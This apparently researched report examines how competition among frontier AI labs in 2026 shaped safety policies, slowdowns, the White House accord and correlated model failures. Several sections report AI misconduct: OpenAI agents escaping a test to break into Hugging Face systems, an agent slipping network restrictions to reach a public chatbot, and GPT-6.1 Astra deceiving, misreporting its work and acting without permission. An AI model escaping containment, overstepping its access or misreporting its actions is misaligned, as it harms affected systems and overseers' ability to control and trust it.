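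Anthropic's main reason for changing the rule is a collective action problem. It argues that if one lab paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, the most careless labs would set the pace, and the lab that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for, so it changed the rule in anticipation of pressure from rivals.

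Anthropic's announcement (2026) also gave reasons that have less to do with rivals. Capability thresholds turned out to be much vaguer than the company had hoped. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high either. Laboratory trials take so long that a stronger model is out before they finish. Governments have also moved slowly, and RAND has judged that its strictest standard for protecting model weights is not currently achievable. A lab without rivals would also face vague tests and unreachable security standards, but it would lose much less by waiting because nobody would overtake it in the meantime.

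Williams and Freund's first reaction was "rather negative". Their main worry was that Anthropic had become more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, because it no longer faced the scrutiny, and perhaps regulation, that breaking a public pledge would have brought. They also thought a pause would have been a credible warning to everyone else. They add that Anthropic let people believe the pledge was firmer than it was, which gives them less reason to trust its new promises. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gives his personal views in the post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had said it might do so if rivals didn't keep to similar commitments, but he agrees that readers could easily have thought the promise was binding.

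Williams and Freund came to see the change more favourably. They had never thought Anthropic likely to pause, and they prefer an honest account of its constraints to a promise it would not keep. The old rule also gave Anthropic a reason to deny that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could trigger a pause. Version 3.0 requires regular Risk Reports, in which Anthropic must explain why it believes the benefits of its models, including some that it uses only internally, justify their risks. Williams and Freund acknowledge that much of this is still self-reporting.

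They also point out that Anthropic has reversed its default for future dangers. It used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals had weaker ones. It now starts from weaker safeguards and will raise them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. The two rules might produce similar results if labs had perfect information, but labs know little about one another's safeguards, and Anthropic itself expects to lack the information it needs in many cases. When it doesn't know what rivals are doing, the new rule leaves out the strong safeguards that the old rule would have kept in place.

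### What Anthropic still promises about competitors

An appendix sets out the commitments that depend on rivals. They mostly concern "highly capable" models, which could replace all of Anthropic's own research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or could dramatically speed up AI progress. These are the commitments in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8:

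| Situation | Commitment |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed to do so |
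| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily by delaying |

The appendix does not oblige Anthropic to delay in a close race where one serious rival has weak safeguards. That is probably the most likely situation, because the best models now rarely lead by more than about three months. In April, Anthropic added a statement to the appendix that it would "strongly consider" pausing even in cases the appendix does not list, a change it calls mostly a clarification. Dropping the pledge hasn't ruled out restraint, since the company delayed a training run by six weeks in November.

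If every lab adopted the commitment to match careful competitors, the result would resemble the stag hunt. The commitment would help keep the labs careful once they all were, but if all were careless, they could honour it without doing anything. At least one lab would have to be careful first for the commitment to take effect.

### Google and Meta

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls the safety and security of frontier models a "global public good" and warns that some safeguards protect society only if all the relevant labs adopt similar ones. When Google decides whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable, it considers what other public models can do and how strong their safeguards are. It reasons that releasing its own model probably adds little risk if similar models have few safeguards. Google does not list rivals' safeguards among the factors for deploying a model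 that could automate AI research, where a rival's carelessness would be a much weaker justification.

Google is less strict about theft. For both kinds of model, it may accept its security as adequate if it matches what others apply to similar models, whereas OpenAI's exception requires OpenAI to stay ahead of the other developer. Google could therefore meet its condition with poor security if every other lab's security were also poor.

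Meta has made one part of its wording stricter and another looser. Under its earlier *Frontier AI Framework*, a model reached the critical threshold if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. A model can hardly do that if a rival's model already makes the scenario possible, so the threshold seems to have depended on what competitors had released. Under the replacement, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, a model only has to "substantially contribute" to such a scenario, which is a stricter standard and depends less on rivals. But Meta previously promised to stop development and take the measures in a table if it could not reduce a critical risk. In the corresponding sentence of the new framework, it promises only the measures in the table.

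Williams and Freund feared that other companies would treat Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Google and Meta published new versions of theirs within two months, probably too soon for Anthropic's example to have shaped them much. Google's is mostly stricter. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considers it an improvement overall because it adds lower thresholds that catch risks earlier and raises the security standard for misuse, although the framework still relies on Google's own judgement. Meta's new threshold is stricter too, but its new version omits the words about stopping development, which is the kind of weakening Williams and Freund feared.

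### Signs of hurry

Labs' written rules show what they are prepared to do, but the causes of their actual release decisions are harder to establish. OpenAI's reported "code red" over Gemini 3 Pro is a fairly clear case of a rival influencing a lab's release date. It doesn't show that OpenAI tested GPT-5.2 less, since a lab can also save time by dropping features or moving staff from other projects.

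It is also unclear whether rivals have influenced changes to testing. OpenAI's 2025 framework puts every covered model through automated tests and reserves slower "deep dives", such as expert attacks on the model or laboratory studies, for cases that seem to need them. OpenAI says that technical advances in reasoning let it release better models more often, so it needs tests that can keep up. It doesn't mention rivals, but a company racing them would also want such tests.

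In October 2024, Anthropic extended the maximum interval between full assessments of its models from three months to six. It said the shorter interval had pushed its staff to test often at the expense of testing well. That would be a good reason even for a lab without competitors, though the change also saves Anthropic time as it competes with other labs.

When Meta released its Muse Spark model on April 8, 2026, it announced a safety report for the model in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). The *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) is dated April 28. If it first appeared then, people used the model for almost three weeks before outsiders could read the evidence for its safety. But the date may be that of a revision, and there is no evidence that the gap was related to a rival's release.

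Governments also influence release dates. Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that the Trump administration asked OpenAI in June 2026 to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 over security concerns, with the government approving access customer by customer. The staggered release would look like voluntary caution to someone who saw only the release dates.

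### OpenAI's slowdowns in 2026

The strongest evidence that a lab can slow down while its rivals are close comes from OpenAI. In July, its AI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A few weeks later, OpenAI also had early signs that its upcoming Astra model might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks, according to the company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reports that OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on models intended for release for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold.

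In a second incident, on September 20, an agent that was supposed to be training offline found a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. A monitoring system sent an alert after 15 minutes, and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then halted training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had better safeguards, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

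On September 28, news broke that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, OpenAI shelved the model because it was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe.

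According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI says that it paused training without knowing whether other labs applied comparable standards, and that the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. The pause counts against the view that close competition makes restraint impossible. OpenAI also says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its new safety requirements continue to slow its releases.

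OpenAI probably lost little by waiting, though. At the recent pace of progress on Epoch AI's index, two weeks amount to about half a point. OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by mid-November. It was also in a good position to wait because GPT-6 Astra kept the highest score on that index until November 9. A lab that was already behind might have decided differently.

OpenAI had other reasons for caution besides concern about catastrophe. The incidents were public and embarrassing. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) notes that the announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, and Altman had already backed a call for the industry to slow down. GPT-6.1 Astra's faults would also have annoyed businesses that let an agent work on their files, because they want it to follow their instructions and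 report truthfully on what it did. OpenAI might therefore have held the model back purely to protect sales. The training pauses are better evidence of concern about safety itself, since customers never see a model in training.

### The case that rivalry raises standards

People who think competition improves safety can point to this overlap between safety and product quality. Customers can leave a supplier whose system lies to them or deletes their data, and a lab with several close rivals loses them faster than a monopolist would. A monopolist also has no competitors whose safety practices it can learn from or be compared with. Anthropic hoped from the beginning that its policy would start a "race to the top", in which labs compete to have better safeguards.

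AI labs have adopted some of their rivals' safety practices. Anthropic published a safety framework in 2023, OpenAI published a similar one within a few months, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. OpenAI's framework credits its rivals in footnotes. OpenAI's reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel ones that Anthropic had introduced, and Meta's framework helped shape its criteria for which dangers to track. Anthropic also reports that some other companies now use classifiers, programs that check requests and answers for bioweapons content, similar to its own. California, New York and the European Union then drew on the labs' voluntary frameworks when they wrote rules that made such frameworks a legal duty for other companies.

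In April 2026, two months after Anthropic introduced Risk Reports, Meta announced its own safety reports, which cover test results, the reasons for each release and any remaining problems. It also began to assess whether its models might escape human control. Given the timing, Meta may have been responding to Anthropic, but it could also have planned both changes before Anthropic's announcement.

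The safety practices that spread among labs were mostly affordable. Anthropic describes the cost of its protections against biological misuse as reasonable. It had far less success persuading the industry that models had reached dangerous thresholds, or turning its own safeguards into joint action with other labs and governments. It then changed its most demanding security standard from a promise to a recommendation. It also commits to matching a competitor's better safeguard, but only when this would cost Anthropic no more than it cost the competitor.

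Labs can also copy each other's leniency. Anthropic broadened its escape clause in October 2024, and OpenAI published its exception for marginal risk six months later. OpenAI may have come up with the idea independently, but a lab that wants an exception can now cite two or three respected competitors that have one.

### Ordinary accidents and rare catastrophes

A market can reward only the kinds of safety that customers can observe. If an AI system fails badly in one conversation out of 10,000, a company that uses it for 100,000 conversations a day sees about ten failures daily and can compare suppliers within a week. But suppose one lab's system has a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe and another's has a 0.5% chance. Either would probably run for decades without one, so customers couldn't tell from experience which was safer, and the market wouldn't reward a lab for spending heavily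 to halve the risk.

The harm from a catastrophe would also fall mostly on other people. A lab worth $1 trillion cannot lose more than that, even if its system does $20 trillion of damage, so its owners would bear at most a twentieth of the loss. Most of the victims would never have been its customers. Google's phrase "global public good" fits because everyone benefits when a lab prevents a catastrophe, whether or not they paid, so the lab can't charge for most of the benefit. Anthropic acknowledges the resulting conflict, saying it wants public goals for safety partly because the work can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities".

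A reasonable reply to the market argument is that everyday and catastrophic faults may share a cause. An agent that ignores its instructions when tidying a database might also ignore them when it has access to something far more dangerous, so a lab that fixes the first problem for its customers may partly fix the second. There were both commercial and safety reasons for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra.

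But GPT-6.1 Astra also shows how customer demand can create the problem. The model was less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", which means giving up before finishing a difficult task. Users dislike laziness, so labs have good reason to train models to persist, but a more persistent model is also more likely to carry on when it should stop and ask. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the right balance between the two remains difficult to find. Astra's fault was visible enough for OpenAI to catch, but a model that overstepped only in rare, high-stakes situations could please customers for years before anyone noticed.

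Labs do spend money on guarding against rare dangers when somebody other than the customer demands it, at least while the cost is low. Bioweapons classifiers do nothing useful for an ordinary subscriber and sometimes block legitimate questions, yet Anthropic activated its protections in May 2025 and some rivals built similar ones. Anthropic's own policy gave it a reason to do this, and fear of scandal or regulation may have influenced other labs.

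### Telling pressure from excuse

Nobody can compare this industry with an otherwise identical one that has a single lab. The public record of what the labs have done is also skewed. A lab gains credit by announcing that it held a model back, but has no reason to announce that it cut a week of testing. Leaks skew the record the other way, because employees are more likely to talk to reporters about a rushed launch than a routine one. Labs' own explanations don't settle the matter, because a lab that wanted to move fast for profit or glory would blame competitors just as readily as one that truly felt forced to keep up.

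If labs logged the planned and actual days of testing for every model, and outside evaluators could read the logs, researchers could check whether testing shrinks in the weeks after a rival's release. The lead has changed hands often enough in 2026 that they could also compare how the same lab behaves when it is ahead and when it is behind. This is more useful than comparing leaders with followers, which differ in other ways too. A lab that hurries because of competition should take more time when it is well ahead, while a lab that uses competition as an excuse would hurry in either case.

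Anthropic's policy could provide some of this evidence. If Anthropic judges that the industry is creating high risk, and justifies going ahead partly by pointing to other companies' systems, it must describe how its capabilities and safeguards compare with theirs and how the comparison affected its decision. Its board and the trust that helps govern the company must both approve. Outsiders could later check whether rivals' capabilities were as close to Anthropic's, and their safeguards as weak, as it had claimed.

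A lab's attitude to common rules also helps show whether competition is what stops it from being careful. If competition is the only obstacle, the lab should welcome such rules, even with strict enforcement. Williams and Freund criticize Anthropic on this point, arguing that its work for stronger regulation lagged behind what its own reasoning implied. OpenAI's leaders now call for common standards so that careful companies don't lose ground, but InfoCom notes that they don't say how the standards would be enforced. A lab gives up very little by supporting a rule that never takes effect. A simpler check is whether a lab adopts safeguards that take almost no time or money, because a lab that neglects those can't plausibly blame its rivals.

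The best evidence on whether competition limits safety testing would come from events that slow one lab for reasons unrelated to the others. The government's request in June to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 was close to such an event, since it gave OpenAI's competitors unexpected extra time. If they used it to test their next models for longer, competition had probably been holding them back. If they kept to their original schedules or hurried to take OpenAI's customers, competitive pressure would look more like an excuse for limited testing or an opportunity to gain business. The labs' internal schedules for that month would be strong evidence of which it was.

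## Attempts by rival labs to slow down together

In principle, four labs should find it easier to agree on a slower pace than forty would. The events of 2026 were a rough test of that idea. Between July and November, the heads of the leading American labs publicly called for slower development, most of the labs signed a joint document at the White House, and one postponed a training run. These events show how close a small group came to agreeing on a limit to the pace of development and a way to detect violations. They don't show how much the small number of labs helped, because there was no industry of forty labs for comparison.

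### The employees' statement of July

*Pacing the Frontier*, a statement signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies in July 2026, warns that labs may be close to automating AI research, after which capabilities could grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. It adds that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

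The statement called for tools that would make it possible to limit how fast labs develop AI. It did not set a limit, and no company promised anything.

The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, although a chief scientist's signature doesn't bind the company. John Schulman, chief scientist of a smaller lab, Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement helps establish common knowledge that labs may need to coordinate. In game theory, a fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Labs in a stag hunt need this reassurance before they pause.

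### Amodei's essay of September 12

Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). One was recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, which he said had made progress drastically faster since about the summer. The other was the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He worried that within six to twelve months, a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

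His plan starts with embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a lab with roughly an employee's access and check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, their governments would seek whatever agreement is possible with authoritarian governments.

Anthropic committed only to giving the evaluators access. That doesn't limit how fast it develops AI, but a speed limit would be hard to enforce without evaluators, because labs could race in secret, as in Fudenberg and Koh's models. A breach would also be easy to notice, because the evaluators would know if Anthropic shut them out.

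According to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Amodei published at 10 a.m., and an hour later Elon Musk, who had stayed out of earlier industry calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right." Sam Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. that "we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m., Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct and the details needed work. Altman also promised to admit embedded evaluators, according to Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked*.

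Four rival labs took the same public position within nine hours, which is hard to imagine in a field of forty. But none of their endorsements included a number, and without a stated baseline, nobody can show that a lab has broken a promise to go slower.

The labs also had strong reasons not to go first. Martin argues in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, for the Council on Foreign Relations, that they saw the situation as a kind of prisoner's dilemma: neither OpenAI nor Anthropic would slow down without some assurance that the other wouldn't take advantage. Both were preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and AI stocks fell in the days after the essay. However, Altman said that OpenAI would stay private for the rest of the year because it had too much safety work to do.

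The plan's later steps needed governments to cooperate, but President Trump refused. Alberto Romero reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump said "whoever wins AI wins".

### The White House accord of September 29

Seventeen days after the essay, Trump and six executives signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended but did not sign. No Chinese developer signed it.

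Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes most of the text. It sets out four layers of controls and audits for each company:

- Internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team that checks whether these controls work and makes sure the company fixes any problems.
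- An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

None of the accord's layers limits the speed of AI development. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the industry, pointed out that the accord never mentions pacing, though several signatories had called for it two weeks earlier.

Martin used to help run the US Treasury's committee on foreign investment, whose agreements with companies must by law be effective, verifiable and enforceable. In *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, he applies the same standard to the accord. The companies say they "believe" each company "should" implement the four layers, and Martin says any government lawyer would strike those two words because nobody can prove such a statement false. The word "will" appears only where the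 companies agree to meet regularly on standards and best practices. This reading is slightly too harsh, because the document ends by saying that the companies "are committed to doing this", which is a promise of controls and audits, though not an enforceable one.

If a company broke the promise, its auditor might notice and tell the board committee, but the four layers don't require either of them to tell the public, the government or the other signatories. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the document names no common auditor or testing method, so two labs could pass audits of very different strictness. Musk described the regular meetings as "generally grading each other's homework", according to Townhall's *President Trump Just Secured a Major AI Safety Accord* (2026). The meetings could expose a careless lab to its rivals, but only if the labs show each other their work, which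 the accord doesn't require.

The small group agreed quickly on who should check safety but did not address how fast anyone may go. This is roughly what the formal models would predict. A lab loses little by accepting audits if its rivals skip them, but it could lose the lead by accepting a speed limit. The accord also leaves the incentive to race unchanged, according to both Martin and Gan's model.

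### What the labs did next

The labs kept releasing new models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, between the essay and the accord. Meta introduced Muse Wonder in October, and Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI released new flagship models in November.

These releases broke no promise, and developers had probably begun most of the training before September. But progress doesn't seem to have slowed. The best score on Epoch AI's index rose five points from GPT-6 Astra's release around the start of September to November 9, about twice as fast as the earlier trend. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range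 of 1.3 to 3 times.

When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in late September, Anthropic also had a chance to show restraint. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz urged Anthropic to hold back its own top models until the end of the year, unless OpenAI released an upgrade or someone else caught up with Opus 5.5. By the time Anthropic released its November models, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had overtaken Opus 5.5 on one index, so Anthropic would arguably have been free to go ahead even if it had accepted the proposal.

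The labs made more progress on the promise of evaluators. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff had employee-like access. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI named four organisations, including METR, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each would work within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, according to Mowshowitz.

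### Amodei's second essay and the six-week delay

On November 30, Amodei set out principles for US legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). They include mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. A lab would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help develop later ones, and an agency could lengthen the wait. The government could block training or deployment that posed an unacceptable risk.

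Anthropic took some steps alone. It delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that dozens of engineers have moved from capabilities to safety and security work, and that more than 100 other employees are following. Smaller-scale research continues.

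These are the only measures in the sequence that limit a lab's speed, and Anthropic adopted them without an agreement. Within hours, Altman and Brockman proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become, but labs could still race towards those limits.

Outsiders may find it hard to tell if Anthropic cheated. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post from Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the new one. Anthropic also decides for itself which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt from the 14-day wait. But the post notes that Anthropic had disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October filing to sell shares. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so the author believes the company did postpone something. METR's staff could also notice a large training run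 if their access covers it.

The post also questions how much the delay hurt Anthropic. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines, though index funds had to buy the stock that day for unrelated reasons. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race.

### Why six weeks becomes two or three days

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that the delay adds a median of two to three days before dangerous capabilities arrive, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

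The estimate comes from the AI Futures Project's model of takeoff, in which AI does a growing share of AI research and each improvement speeds up the next. The forecasters compare when the model reaches milestones with and without a policy. Because the inputs are so uncertain, they report the median of a wide range of outcomes.

The figure is small because the delay stops only one part of the lab's research. Staff can still look for better algorithms, run smaller experiments and use the models they already have. In a hypothetical example, if the new model would make research 6% faster than the current one does, getting it 42 days late would set the lab back by 6% of 42 days, or about two and a half days of progress. The loss would be far larger if the new model were a huge improvement, or if the lab stopped all its research for those six weeks.

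A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to every new model. Lifland's figures assume that a lab keeps to the wait throughout the takeoff. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to calculate the delay to superintelligence.

| Milestone | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a longer wait |
| --- | --- | --- |
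| AI fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks | About 2 months (60–90 days' wait) |
| AI can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | 3.5–5 months (60–90 days' wait) |
| Superintelligence | 37 days | 126 days (60 days' wait) |

Even these delays are modest because, as Gould and Bostock explain, researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. In September, Amodei had written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The wait he proposes for everyone would add about four months.

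Lifland's estimate measures only the delay in capabilities, not what Anthropic's staff achieve in six weeks of extra work on security and alignment, which was the stated purpose. If they make it much harder to steal the model's weights, the benefit could be greater than that of a two- or three-day delay alone. The estimate depends on AI continuing to speed up AI research, which the group expects to be fully automated in 2027, sooner than many other forecasters do.

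### Is a joint slowdown a cartel?

Members of a cartel agree to supply less than they would in competition, so that they can charge more. Labs that agreed to develop new models more slowly would also be restricting supply. They would save money on training and could charge premium prices for the best existing models for longer. Having only a few firms that can watch one another and respond quickly makes both a safety agreement and a cartel easier.

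Profits alone don't show whether an agreement is a safety measure or a cartel. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing can be profitable because it spares the firms a ruinous disaster, so a sincere safety agreement can still make its members richer. The agreement's terms are more informative. An agreement that lets labs compete freely on price, allows faster progress once safety work has caught up, and gives outsiders the evidence would make a poor cartel. The labs' promises so far restrict supply so little that the charge of forming a cartel applies mainly to what they might agree to next.

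American antitrust law makes a private deal between labs to slow down risky, even if the motives are good. The Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court held that competitors can't justify such a ban by claiming that competition itself is dangerous. Labs that privately agreed to delay their models would have to explain why their case is different.

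The usual reply to antitrust concerns is that the government should set the limit. Each lab may slow down on its own and ask Congress for a law, and a limit imposed by Congress isn't an agreement between rivals. Joint work on safety standards is also easier to defend than a joint cap on development. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. The White House accord doesn't protect the labs from antitrust claims, because it lacks the force of law. Antitrust law may therefore partly explain why the labs have made separate promises, but it doesn't explain why those promises were so vague, since a lab can announce a specific limit on its own development without consulting anyone.

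### Do the rules protect incumbents?

David Sacks, a former Trump official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic on September 12 to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their call was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt by companies to shape regulation to serve themselves. Anthropic's delay partly meets that challenge. Sacks still made the same accusation against the November plan, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

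According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video startup, objected that rules only companies with many lawyers can follow would let incumbents keep out new competitors. Le Pogam also complained that Amodei says a lot about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could shut it down.

The charge that these rules favor incumbents is stronger for some rules than for others. Risk assessments and outside audits have fixed costs, which weigh more on a company with 200 employees than on one with 5,000. A waiting period restricts only labs that have built a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities, so a startup well behind the frontier would be unaffected and could catch up somewhat while the leaders waited. But a newcomer that did reach the frontier would face the same wait, with less money to cover its expenses.

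Companies that want to capture regulation often ask for a weak federal law that overrides stricter state ones. Mowshowitz notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei, by contrast, presents his principles as a minimum and opposes broadly overriding state laws. Amodei also wants officials to follow a defined administrative process, to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland doubts that anyone can avoid disputed judgement calls while the science of risk assessment is so immature, but still prefers the government to have the final say, because a company weighs the risks and benefits of its products in its own interest.

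### Would Chinese developers catch up?

Amodei put a limit on his own proposal, writing that if American labs slow down by more than their lead, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. To protect the lead, he wants tighter controls on chip exports, better defences against theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation, as The Indian Express reports in *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

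The objection assumes that Chinese labs would keep their present speed. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* disputes this, using estimates from the think tank IFP. The top American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. Past trends suggest this should give them a lead of about 13 months, but the actual lead is about six or seven. IFP attributes the difference to distillation, and ChinaTalk adds other benefits of following, such as copying proven techniques. If Chinese labs make half their progress this way, they would slow down when the American labs did.

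If American labs held each model back for longer before releasing it, Chinese labs would have to wait for new outputs to copy, so the true gap might hold steady or even widen. The delay wouldn't slow progress inside the American labs, however. Capping the computing power they use for research would slow it, but would also shrink their lead. If a 16-fold advantage is worth 13 months, each halving of it shortens the lead by a little over three months, because 16 is four doublings. American labs could then halve their research computing once and probably stay ahead, but they couldn't halve it three times and do so.

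These figures are based on past trends and scarce evidence about distillation. Anthropic says its new defences may have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%, although it expects attackers to find ways around them. If the defences hold, Chinese labs will fall further behind, but they will also depend less on American progress, so a later American slowdown would slow them less.

The US lead over China seems large enough to allow a slowdown of some months. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, longer than any plausible lead, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and would resume only if negotiations failed. His plan would risk much more on reciprocity than anything the labs have proposed.

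In an early public reaction from China, the newspaper Global Times called the September proposal an attempt to curb the country's AI development, according to Romero. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) argues that a pact could work without trust if it had shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. When Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, met in Washington in September, official accounts mentioned dialogue and stronger cooperation on AI but no limit on development, according to The Indian Express' *US and China are unlikely to limit the development*. The White House also began setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could stop an accident from turning into a conflict, but neither government could use it to find out how fast the other's labs were moving.

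## Tests of whether models from different labs fail in the same ways

Suppose each of four labs has a 10% chance of building a dangerous system. If the labs fail independently, the chance that at least one builds such a system is 34%, and the chance that all four do is 0.01%. If their failures coincide perfectly, both chances are 10%.

As in the earlier example with a 1% risk per lab, correlated failure lowers the risk of catastrophe if one faulty system is enough to cause it. Correlated failure raises the risk if sound systems could contain a faulty one, for example by checking its work or defending networks against it. In that example, the increase was a thousandfold.

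Partial similarity is more realistic, and even a little similarity can do a lot of harm. In the table below, each lab's total risk stays at 10%, but part of that risk comes from a single fault that would affect all four labs.

| Chance of a fault common to all four | At least one lab fails | All four fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 34% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 32% | 1% |
| 5% | 23% | 5% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% |

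A 1% chance of a fault shared by all four labs barely changes the chance that at least one lab fails, but it makes all four about 100 times more likely to fail together. The correlation between any two labs' failures would be only 0.09, which someone comparing labs in pairs could easily dismiss.

Nobody can measure the correlation between catastrophes that haven't happened. Researchers have measured ordinary mistakes and staged misbehaviour instead.

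### Mistakes on questions with right answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong had picked the same wrong option. It used the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions on one public leaderboard, HELM, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on another, run by Hugging Face. On average, the two models picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on HELM and 42% on the Hugging Face leaderboard. Random choices among the wrong options would match 33% of the time on HELM and 13% on the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options. More accurate models matched more often, even when they came from different companies.

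Overall agreement is harder to interpret, because two accurate models agree often just by both being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with the following measure:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two models that each answer 80% of five-option questions correctly would, if they were independent, both be right 64% of the time and pick the same wrong option 1% of the time, so chance agreement is 65%. If they actually agree 79% of the time, they are 0.14 above chance out of a possible 0.35, which gives a similarity of 0.14/0.35 = 0.4. The full measure also uses the probability a model gives to each option. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy, compared each with models from other developers in its group, and found that similarity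 rose with accuracy.

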